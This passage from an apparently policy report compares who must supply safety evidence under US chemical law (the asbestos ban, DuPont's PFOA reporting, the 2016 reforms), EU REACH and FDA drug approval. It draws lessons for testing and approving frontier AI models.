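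Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic but objected that EPA had compared only two situations, no further rules and no asbestos, when the Act required it to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection. The court wanted EPA to start with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and work out the costs and benefits of each stricter one before reaching a ban. EPA also needed "substantial evidence" for its conclusions, a more demanding test than courts normally apply to agency rules.

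Several of the court's criticisms were fair. EPA had declined to weigh the dangers of the likely substitutes, although some were known carcinogens. A study EPA had commissioned left open whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe on vehicles designed for asbestos ones. Parts of the ban also looked very expensive. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million per life.

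By EPA's figures, the average cost for the whole rule was much lower, roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths EPA expected to prevent. The judges wrote that they would have been "tempted to uphold" the ban on these products if the manufacturers had disputed only its estimated costs and benefits.

The court also decided who had to supply the missing evidence. EPA had offered to exempt products for which no substitute appeared in time, and argued that it could therefore ban them before anyone knew whether a substitute would exist. The court noted that a company would have to justify its own exemption, and held that EPA could not lighten its burden in this way. But EPA did not have to look for dangers in every substitute; it had to consider credible evidence of danger only once somebody produced it.

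EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices* explains that the ban survived only for new uses of asbestos and for five existing kinds of product, such as flooring felt. Rothschild (2024) writes that after the decision EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the original Act. EPA officials told GAO that a rule's costs are usually easier to document than a chemical's risks, and that they found it hard to prove that any rule was the least burdensome option. Ten years and a hundred studies had not been enough to sustain the full asbestos ban, so EPA had poor prospects of banning a less studied chemical. A regulator under the same duty would have to show that filters or restricted access were inadequate before it could block the release of a frontier model, and the developer would hold most of the evidence about both.

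### What DuPont knew about PFOA

One duty in the Act did not depend on EPA acting first. Under section 8(e), a company must tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a "substantial risk". DuPont's handling of PFOA shows how much this duty can achieve when the company already has the data.

PFOA is a synthetic chemical that stays in the human body for years. Starting in 1951, DuPont used it to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. According to EPA's memorandum explaining its later settlement with DuPont, the company studied pregnant workers and their babies in 1981 and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. DuPont did not send the results to EPA, which had only animal data on the question.

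DuPont also tested drinking water near the plant from 1984. In June 1991 it set itself a guideline of one part per billion of PFOA in water, though it later said the figure was provisional until the following February. That same month it began reviewing its water results to decide whether it had to report them. One sample had contained 3.9 parts per billion, but according to EPA, DuPont decided that no report was necessary.

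In 1997 EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's hazardous-waste permit. DuPont replied within about a month and left out the 1981 blood results.

EPA finally received them in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents through a class action over contaminated drinking water. EPA's exhibit list records a submission of 951 pages. The agency filed its complaint against DuPont in July 2004. Within about a month, DuPont had new blood results for twelve people living near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, against a national background of about 5. Bilott sent those results to EPA too, in September.

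While the two sides negotiated, DuPont gave EPA 41 boxes of documents. EPA had already seen most of the contents, but it found three unreported studies from 1997 in which rats inhaled related chemicals. DuPont also handed over blood results from 2002 for ten more local residents.

The December 2005 settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e). DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any environmental law. But the theoretical maximum for withholding the 1981 results alone was $183.8 million, which EPA calculated by applying the highest daily fine to almost twenty years of nonreporting.

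The gap came largely from weaknesses in EPA's legal position. The highest daily fine applied only if the missing information had directly disrupted the agency's work. DuPont was ready to argue that EPA had already learned much the same thing from the company's animal data. If a judge had agreed, the maximum would have fallen to $6.1 million. A five-year time limit on penalties might instead have cut the maximum to $16.6 million, or barred the claim.

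EPA had also weakened its own case on the drinking water. In 1991 it invited companies to search their files and report old findings in return for limited penalties, and DuPont signed up. EPA suspended part of its guidance on reporting contamination while it worked on a new version. A 1996 amendment to its agreement with DuPont waived penalties for some of the contamination data. The judge in the PFOA case wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of how the documents fitted together. Given these risks, the settlement was defensible, but the penalty was less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 results.

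To punish DuPont under the reporting duty, EPA had to prove that the company held information pointing to a substantial risk from PFOA and had not reported it. EPA did not have to prove that PFOA had injured anyone. It believed the case would deter others and noted a significant increase in industry reports after filing the complaint, though some of the extra material fell below the legal threshold. The settlement also required DuPont to pay independent laboratories to test whether nine of its products break down into PFOA, so EPA obtained new tests without spending years on a testing rule. EPA later used information from the settlement in orders to protect drinking water around the plant.

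The duty did much less to bring the facts out in the first place. DuPont decided whether its findings were serious enough to report, and EPA could not check a decision it did not know about. The evidence emerged because residents sued over their water and their lawyer passed on what he found.

If DuPont had never studied its pregnant workers, it would have had nothing to report in 1981 and would not have faced the most serious charge against it. This is the "penalty for knowledge" that Wagner described.

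### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress rewrote the Act in June 2016, with support from both parties and the chemical industry. *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019), a blog post by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, called this the first major reform of the Act since 1976.

The new law largely removed this circular requirement. When EPA needs data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one, it can now order the company to run tests without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It must still explain in writing why it needs the data. Congress also deleted the "least burdensome" requirement that had defeated the asbestos ban, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals.

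Congress reversed the default for new chemicals, so EPA must now make a finding before production can begin. If it concludes that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. The company still does not have to submit a fixed set of tests with its notice, but if the information is insufficient, EPA must restrict the chemical and can require tests.

In March 2024, EPA used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the country, 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos. Some chlorine plants have up to twelve years to stop using it. In June 2025, under a new administration, EPA told the court hearing challenges to the rule that it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped its plan to reconsider the following month.

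In 2023 GAO reported that EPA had missed most of its deadlines for existing chemicals since 2016. Between 2017 and 2022 EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of its new chemical reviews on time. GAO found that the agency had difficulty recruiting and training enough staff.

Those figures support the industry's main complaint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told a House committee in March 2026 that problems in the new-chemicals programme had caused delays, and it asked for changes to strengthen manufacturing and innovation. Under the old default, a company could begin production after 90 days even if the agency was slow, but now it has to wait. The delay can also reduce safety if the new chemical would have replaced a more harmful one.

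Supporters of the 2016 law reply that it works and that Congress should not weaken it. Clean Water Action's campaign page, *Protect the Toxic Substances Control Act from the Chemical Lobby*, cites bans on the solvents trichloroethylene and methylene chloride. GAO's findings also suggest that giving EPA enough qualified staff could remedy the delays without shifting the burden. More staff would also help EPA review existing chemicals. These stay on sale during review, so the staff shortage protects their makers, even though it frustrates companies with new products.

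### The attempt to change the law again

House Republicans released a draft bill in January 2026 that would make it harder for EPA to extend its reviews of new chemicals (Borst, 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*). The draft would also speed up approval of chemicals that certain other countries already allow, according to a press report reproduced by the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Paul Tonko, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, who had worked on the 2016 reform, said he had "serious concerns" (Tonko, 2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*).

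A less conspicuous provision of the draft would have EPA, when it evaluates a chemical, give priority to exposures that are "more likely than not" to result in unreasonable risk, according to a summary published by Hill Heat (2026). This standard of proof would require EPA to judge which exposures are probably dangerous before studying them closely, which would bring back some of the old circularity. It would also give less priority to an exposure with a 10% chance of causing a very serious harm, even where the expected harm from ignoring it was greater.

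A Senate committee followed in February with a narrower draft that focuses on new chemicals and would extend EPA's power to charge companies fees for 20 years (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

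EPA has meanwhile been easing the duty to report. In November 2025 it proposed narrowing the scope of reporting under the Act. It also again postponed the deadline for manufacturers to report on PFAS, the family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to undo that delay, as Borst reported in *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline* (2026).

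Congress may no longer pass the larger changes. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Aidala wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) that the outgoing Congress might still renew EPA's fees before the end of the year, but would probably not make more substantive changes to the Act.

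## European chemical law, where no safety data means no market access

EPA had to justify its requests for data on chemicals that were already on sale, whereas the European Union requires a company to supply data before it may sell a chemical. The rule comes from REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), the short name for *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). The regulation took effect in June 2007, and its Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". Companies have since filed safety data on thousands of chemicals, but German and European officials have found that much of it falls short of what the law requires.

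### Who carries the burden at each stage

REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, is based on the principle that companies must make sure their chemicals do not harm people or the environment. Any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Polymers are exempt, and substances used only for research can get an exemption of five years or more.

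To register, the company submits a dossier that identifies the substance, lists its uses and summarises the safety studies. The dossier must contain a minimum set of test results and any other relevant safety information the company has. REACH therefore combines a duty to disclose safety information with a duty to obtain it, which the original US Act did not do. At ten tonnes or more a year, the company must also write a chemical safety report. If its own assessment shows that the substance is hazardous, it must estimate how much people and the environment will be exposed to it in each use, and apply the measures needed to control the risk.

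Companies that register the same substance normally submit the test data together, through one lead company, and share the cost. A company can file separately, with an explanation, if joint filing would be disproportionately expensive or reveal trade secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead company's choice of data.

In the next stage, evaluation, ECHA checks some of the dossiers and rules on companies' proposals for further tests, while national authorities look more closely at substances that worry them. Either process can lead to a demand for more data, but an official must first work out what is missing.

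Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or build up in living things. The authorities must show that a substance has one of these properties. Once the European Commission lists it, companies need permission to use it after a set date. To get permission, a company must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

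The burden returns to the authorities when they want to restrict a substance, which can mean banning it completely. ECHA or a national government must make the case that the risk is unacceptable. One expert committee reviews the risk and another reviews the costs and benefits before the Commission decides.

| Stage | Who must produce the evidence | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company | The company may not make or sell the substance |
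| Evaluation | Officials identify a gap, then the company fills it | Sales continue |
| Authorisation | Officials show a dangerous property, then the company justifies its use | Use continues if officials fail, and stops after the set date if the company fails |
| Restriction | Officials show an unacceptable risk | Use continues |

The "no data, no market" rule applies only to registration. After that, the default again favours the company unless officials get the substance onto the authorisation list.

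### One solvent at four levels of production

Suppose a company invents a solvent and its sales grow. The table shows some of the main tests the company must add at each level. The costs are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Tonnes a year | Main additions to the dossier | Total spent on data | Cost per tonne of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Physical properties, a mutation test in bacteria, toxicity to water fleas and algae, how readily the solvent breaks down | €50,000 | €10,000 |
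| 50 | Mutation tests in mammalian cells, a 28-day animal study, the chemical safety report | €200,000 | €4,000 |
| 500 | A 90-day animal study, effects on unborn young in one species, build-up in fish | €600,000 | €1,200 |
| 5,000 | Effects on fertility and offspring, effects on unborn young in a second species | €1,500,000 | €300 |

The requirements change at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Requiring the full set of data at five tonnes would cost €300,000 a tonne in this example, and the solvent would probably never reach the market. Tonnage is also a convenient trigger because the company already counts what it sells, and the duty to test begins without anyone having to show that the solvent might be dangerous. But tonnage is counted per company, so ten companies making nine tonnes each can put 90 tonnes on the market and all stay in the lowest band.

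The slogan is slightly misleading from 100 tonnes, because a company can register with a proposal to carry out the more demanding studies instead of their results. ECHA must approve the proposal before any animal testing starts, but the company can sell the substance in the meantime. A German review of dossiers for substances registered by 2010 found that 196 of 1,814 still contained a proposal for a reproductive toxicity study in March 2014. The reviewers thought these studies had probably not been done or finished.

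The rules were less strict for older chemicals. Companies could keep selling them until they had to be registered, with the last deadline in 2018. For an older chemical made in amounts of one to ten tonnes, companies had to submit only data on its physical properties, unless there were already signs that it might be hazardous.

### What the companies filed

Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* reports that companies had made nearly 90,000 registrations by the final deadline for older chemicals in May 2018. Many cover the same substance. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) lists 32,515 registrations covering 10,708 substances for that last deadline, which applied to amounts of one to 100 tonnes.

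The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment made the most systematic outside check of the dossiers' contents. In *REACH Compliance*, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) screened 1,814 dossiers for chemicals made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. They checked eight items in each, including mutations, effects on reproduction, harm to wildlife and environmental exposure. In 58% of dossiers, at least one item failed to meet the requirements. Another 42% had no clear failure but contained something the screening could not settle, and one dossier met the requirements on all eight items.

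The failure rate sounds worse than it is because a single gap was enough to fail a whole dossier. If each of eight items independently had a 10% chance of failing, 57% of dossiers would fail on at least one. Most of the failed dossiers fell short on only one or two items. Springer and colleagues acknowledged that this was a strict way to count, but defended it because the data were basic and the chemicals were made in very large amounts, in some cases hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year.

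The institute then re-examined many of the undecided cases. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) reported failure rates between 12% and 61%, depending on the item. EVISA (2018), a chemistry website, reported that 32% of the 1,814 chemicals broke EU law and 31% complied. Those two figures are probably averages across the items. They can't be counts of whole dossiers, since 58% had already failed the first screening.

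In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) examined in depth a random sample of 500 dossiers for chemicals in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band. On average, 45% of the entries complied, 24% did not, and 31% remained undecided. Among entries on harm to wildlife, 46% did not comply.

ECHA's own checks found higher failure rates, but ECHA mostly picked dossiers it had reason to doubt, so the German figures are a better guide to the typical dossier. ECHA's checks do go deeper, and they can legally oblige the company to act. By the end of 2013, ECHA had completed checks on more than 1,000 dossiers and found 69% non-compliant, its director of evaluation wrote in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*, a collection of workshop abstracts. In 2018 it asked for more information in 211 of 286 cases, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a nonprofit.

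The law originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of dossiers, and the minimum rose to 20% in 2019. The legal news service JD Supra reported that ECHA had checked about 15,000 registrations by the end of 2023, or 21% of the full ones. From 2021 to 2025, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*, the agency evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information. The EU Chemicals Platform, summarising the same ECHA report, says the agency found that dossiers have improved. But ECHA still listed poor data and late updates as problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

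### Why a complete dossier can be a weak one

Before ECHA registers a substance, it checks that the dossier is complete, but not that the data are of good quality. A company can therefore meet the condition for market access by entering something in every required field, and the quality of its data may be reviewed only later or not at all.

The safety data don't have to come from tests of the substance itself. A company may argue that a test is technically impossible or unnecessary, for example because nobody will be exposed. It may also use read-across, inferring a chemical's hazards from tests of a similar one. In the 100 to 1,000 tonne band, Oertel and colleagues found an accepted standard study of the substance itself in only about 12% of entries. About 57% relied on a waiver or substitute data, most often read-across.

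Read-across can be good science. The company might show that two substances share a chemical group, or break down into the same products in the body, and then cite a sound study of the better-known one. In the 2020 report, 61% of the read-across arguments passed, but the reviewers checked only whether the company gave an appropriate justification and cited an acceptable study. They did not judge whether the inference was scientifically sound, which would have required an in-depth analysis of each case.

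Even an apparently direct test may have used a substance other than the registered one. Oertel and colleagues compared the substance tested in each key study with the one the company had registered, using dossiers for the largest-volume chemicals and excluding studies labelled as read-across. The substances did not match in 28% of the remaining studies, though some of these may have been read-across that the company forgot to label.

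Companies also save money by filing a weak argument in place of a test. Suppose a required study costs €300,000, ECHA checks one dossier in five, and a company that is caught only has to do the study late. The weak argument then has an expected cost of €60,000. Under the old minimum of checking 5% of dossiers, it would have been €15,000. With one check in five, a company that is caught would have to pay a fine of €1.2 million on top of the study for the weak argument's expected cost to equal the cost of testing. A company that expects a bad result has even more to gain from delay.

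Chemicals that look dangerous are more likely to be checked, because ECHA chooses many of its targets. National authorities can also impose penalties. CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* (2018) reports ECHA's view that a large majority of companies supply the missing information once ECHA issues a decision. This suggests that the decisions are effective, but also that many of those companies could have supplied the data earlier.

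Some of the failures were probably honest mistakes. Springer and colleagues found the highest failure rate, 28%, for mutation tests, where the result of one test determines which test comes next. They thought companies might have misread the rules, and admitted that parts of the regulation and ECHA's guidance were possibly unclear. The German reviews examined only what companies filed, so they can't show whether a given failure was a mistake or deliberate.

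### Small firms, laboratory animals and slow bans

In the solvent example, the cost per tonne is more than thirty times higher at five tonnes than at 5,000, so small producers have good reason to complain. The drafters anticipated this and wrote in the preamble that the law should take special account of its effect on small and medium-sized firms. These firms pay lower registration fees. They also pay only for the shared data that their own tonnage band requires, so a company making five tonnes of the solvent owes nothing towards the 90-day study. These concessions reduce the cost but also the evidence, since REACH requires the least data on chemicals made in small amounts.

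Requiring more safety data conflicts with limiting animal testing, because more data on long-term toxicity usually means more experiments on rats, rabbits and fish. REACH requires companies to avoid tests on vertebrates wherever another method will do, and to share the results of such tests so that nobody repeats them. For this reason it freely allows read-across, in which a company infers a substance's toxicity from data on similar substances. As a result, ECHA has to find the flaw in an inference, which can be much harder than noticing that a study is missing.

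Campaigners object that restrictions take too long, and HEJSupport's *Progress in Chemicals Management Must Be Matched by Faster Action* says many planned ones remain delayed while people are still exposed to the substances. The Commission has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and has six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). EPA adopted fewer in the first three decades of the US Act. Having the companies' data probably helps European officials justify restrictions, but they also never faced the "least burdensome" test that defeated the American asbestos ban.

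### The revision that never came

The Commission announced in 2020 that it would revise REACH. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, the revision aimed to make more of the dossiers comply with the law, simplify authorisation and restriction, and catch more imports that break the rules. The Commission postponed its proposal several times. In September 2025 its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected a draft. The following month the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told national ministers that there was no timeline, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*.

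On 27 April 2026, Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision after all. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reported her reason: companies needed legal certainty, and this was the wrong time to reopen the law. The Food Packaging Forum noted that the Commission can still make minor changes without the Parliament and the Council. In August, The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reported that nobody expected major changes soon. ECHA will therefore have to keep improving the dossiers mainly by checking them.

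### What could take the place of tonnage for AI models

For a frontier model, the obvious substitute for tonnage is the computing power used in training, which the EU's AI Act already uses as a threshold. As with tonnage, the company already knows the figure. But tonnage roughly measures how much of a substance people will encounter, while training compute roughly measures what a model can do. The number of users would be closer to tonnage, but it would be a poor guide to the worst risks, because a single user with a sufficiently capable model might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A regulator who wanted tiered requirements like those in REACH could require basic tests above a certain amount of compute, and more demanding ones before the developer offers the model to the public or lets it act without supervision.

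Checking the results would be easier in one respect, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. ECHA has checked about a fifth of its tens of thousands of registrations. An AI regulator with enough skilled staff could examine every dossier before the model's release, so a developer could no longer hope that a weak one would go unexamined.

The tests themselves are the bigger difficulty. REACH requires recognised test methods and good laboratory practice for most new toxicity studies. A laboratory that doubts a 90-day study of the solvent can repeat it with the same solvent and written method and see whether the animals fall ill at the same doses. Tests for dangerous capabilities have no comparable standard for elicitation, and an outside laboratory needs the developer's help to repeat one. The developer may also retrain the model between testing and sale. The mismatched samples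 in the German review suggest that differences between the tested and sold versions would be common even among companies acting in good faith.

Developers would also be tempted to use their own version of read-across, arguing that a new model is so similar to its tested predecessor that it doesn't need full testing. Chemists have some theory for why molecules with similar structures tend to behave alike, and their predictions still go wrong. Such predictions are not yet reliable for AI models.

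## Drug approval, where the maker must prove its case before sale

Under REACH, a company can start selling a chemical once its dossier is complete, and officials may never check whether the data are any good. Under American drug law, by contrast, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the company's evidence and approved the drug. Congress adopted this rule in two steps, each after a disaster.

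### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval rules for AI, the company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance before 633 crates went out. No law required Massengill to test the product for toxicity, and nobody did until doctors reported deaths. It killed more than 100 people. The FDA seized the stock on the legal ground that the label said "elixir", a word reserved for products containing alcohol, when the product contained no alcohol.

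The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 placed the burden of production on companies by requiring them to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. However, FDA normally had only 60 days to object, and if it did not, the company could begin sales. The original Toxic Substances Control Act later treated official silence as permission for new chemicals too.

The 60-day rule almost let thalidomide onto the American market. The drug was a popular sedative in Europe when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. While she waited, doctors abroad connected the drug with severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. *Certified Safe* counts 17 cases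 in the United States. Some of the American mothers had received thalidomide from their doctors, because the 1938 Act let companies distribute unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision.

The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 ended the automatic approval of drugs when FDA did not object in time, and gave the agency control over human trials. They also required companies to show that a drug works. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry's prices and claims for years, and the thalidomide scandal gave him the votes he needed.

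The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, explains that this evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts and must let such experts conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug does what its label claims. A well-controlled study normally compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, randomly assigns patients to the two groups, and keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is in which. Congress specified the kind of study but left experts to judge how convincing the results are.

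Congress also applied the new standard to drugs already on sale. In 1966 FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety evidence alone. By 1984 the agency had dealt with more than 3,400 products and found over 1,000 of them ineffective. The drugs' makers had to supply the evidence, a demand with no comparable counterpart for makers of older industrial chemicals. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court held that FDA could withdraw a drug without a hearing if its maker could not point to any adequate and well-controlled study.

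### The route to approval today

A company begins with laboratory and animal tests, then files an investigational new drug application. Human trials may start 30 days later unless FDA objects. Early trials use a few dozen volunteers to look for side effects and a tolerable dose. Later trials use up to a few hundred patients to see whether the drug shows promise. The final, "pivotal" trials are meant to prove that it works, often in hundreds or thousands of patients. FDA advises companies to agree with it on a plan for proving effectiveness before these final trials begin.

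| Stage | What the company must supply | What happens if FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Laboratory and animal results, manufacturing details, a trial plan | Trials may begin after 30 days |
| Application to sell | Results and data from all relevant trials | The drug stays off the market |
| After approval | Reports of harm, and any further studies FDA has ordered | The drug stays on sale |

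The default rule is strictest before a drug goes on sale, when the most people are about to be exposed to it. A first trial puts only a few consenting volunteers at risk, so Congress allowed it to go ahead unless an official objects. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) proposes a pilot programme to shorten this early stage further.

Drug trials are too small to find rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. A drug that harmed one patient in 10,000 would probably pass, and could then harm 100 of its first million users. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after approval and can order further studies.

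For some serious diseases, the company can also postpone part of the proof. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* describes accelerated approval, which dates from 1992. The company first shows an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is likely to predict a real benefit. It then sells the drug while it runs a trial to confirm the benefit. Because the company is already earning money from the drug, it has less reason to finish the trial quickly than one still waiting for approval.

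### One trial or two

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful pivotal trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one, plus "confirmatory evidence" such as results for a related disease or for similar drugs. Companies increasingly used this option. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 were supported by one pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals were most often supported by one study.

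In February, FDA commissioner Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, a senior FDA official, announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default rather than the exception (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). FDA issued the draft guidance in June. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that it could shift the burden onto FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The guidance is still a draft, and both men have since left their posts. On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that the agency was again getting a temporary head.

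A trial usually counts as positive if a useless drug would do that well by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. A useless drug therefore passes one trial 250 times in 10,000, but passes two only about 6 times in 10,000, as Prasad and Makary acknowledge. Those figures don't tell a patient how likely an approved drug is to be useless, which also depends on how many useless drugs companies put into trials. Suppose they test 10,000 drugs, and each trial detects 90% of the drugs that work:

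| | 10% of the drugs work | 50% of the drugs work |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass one trial | 900 | 4,500 |
| Useless drugs that pass one trial | 225 | 125 |
| Share of passing drugs that are useless | 20% | 2.7% |
| Working drugs that pass two trials | 810 | 4,050 |
| Useless drugs that pass two trials | about 6 | about 3 |
| Share of passing drugs that are useless | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The second trial makes the most difference when few of the candidates work. But in the first column, it also rejects 90 working drugs that had passed the first trial.

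The new policy replaces the second trial with confirmatory evidence, so its effect depends on how well that evidence separates working drugs from useless ones. If laboratory findings support 90% of the working drugs and 20% of the useless ones, then 810 working drugs and 45 useless ones are approved in the first column. About 5% of approved drugs are then useless, a much smaller share than with one trial alone but a much larger share than with two.

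Prasad and Makary argue that scientists now understand far more about how drugs act, which in effect moves companies towards the right-hand column. They would still consider asking for a second trial if a drug's mechanism was "nebulous". Under the draft guide, a single trial may also have to meet a stricter statistical standard if the drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand. Their argument about cost is also reasonable, since they put a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. Their point that two badly designed trials prove little is less convincing, because bad design should be fixed however many trials are required.

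Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the policy's proponents cited no evidence for the "surge in drug development" they expected. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior FDA officials were uneasy about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

These figures assume that FDA hears about every trial. If a company could run five trials of a useless drug and report only the successes, it would have a 12% chance of at least one success. Its chance of at least two would be about 59 in 10,000, almost ten times the chance of two successes if it ran only two trials.

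### Why FDA can rely on the seller's own tests

FDA rarely tests a new drug itself. The company that hopes to sell the drug designs the trials, pays for them and reports the results. This seems to invite cheating because a drug company, like the AI developer in the earlier example, might profit most from a sham test. FDA deals with this mainly by controlling what happens before and after the test.

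*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) describes how FDA checks a company's evidence. A company must register with FDA every trial it intends to use in support of an application. It must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, so it can't measure ten outcomes and afterwards present the best one as the purpose of the trial. When it applies for approval, it hands over the raw data, and FDA's statisticians run their own analyses. FDA inspectors can visit trial sites and compare patients' records with the submitted data, and a company that falsifies results risks prosecution.

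Turner and colleagues used this system to find out what evidence doctors were missing. They obtained FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles. FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. The questionable trials included some in which the drug fell short on the main outcome but succeeded on several lesser ones.

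| FDA's judgment | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable (12) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative (24) | 5 | 3 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared successful. According to the FDA, the success rate was 51%. Eleven articles presented a negative or questionable trial as positive. In those trials, the main result was not statistically significant, and the articles highlighted another finding as if it had been the main one.

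The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than in FDA's full set of trials. Turner and colleagues measured the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations, a unit based on how much patients vary. The average gap was 0.41 in the published articles and 0.31 in the full set, so the published benefit was about a third larger. Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers included the unpublished trials, according to Psychiatric News.

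The study couldn't determine whether companies had withheld the bad results or journals had rejected them, but it does provide a rare comparison of two sets of rules applied to the same trials. The FDA had a nearly complete picture because it had required companies to register their trials and methods beforehand. The journals, which doctors continued to rely on when prescribing, published only the submissions that appealed to them.

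The study also shows a weakness in FDA's own standard. FDA approved all 12 drugs even though about half of their trials had not succeeded. The two-trial rule required two successes but set no fixed limit on the number of failures. Under the new draft guide, FDA will weigh all the relevant trials, and a clear failure in one may cast doubt on a success in another.

Since 2007, federal law has required companies to register most trials on a public website and generally to post the results within a year of completion. Kaplan found that for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, the average study missed that deadline.

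### Medicines that came late or never

Patients can also die because a good drug is still waiting for approval. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of this harm in 1973. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier figures to predict what would have happened without the amendments and concluded that the law had caused the fall. He found little sign that doctors had wasted much money on ineffective drugs under the old rules. He estimated that, on balance, the amendments cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

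At about the same time, William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that many new drugs had reached British patients first. Critics called the delay the "drug lag". They argued that an official who approves a harmful drug will face a congressional hearing, while one who delays a good drug will probably never hear from the patients it would have saved, because they don't know it exists.

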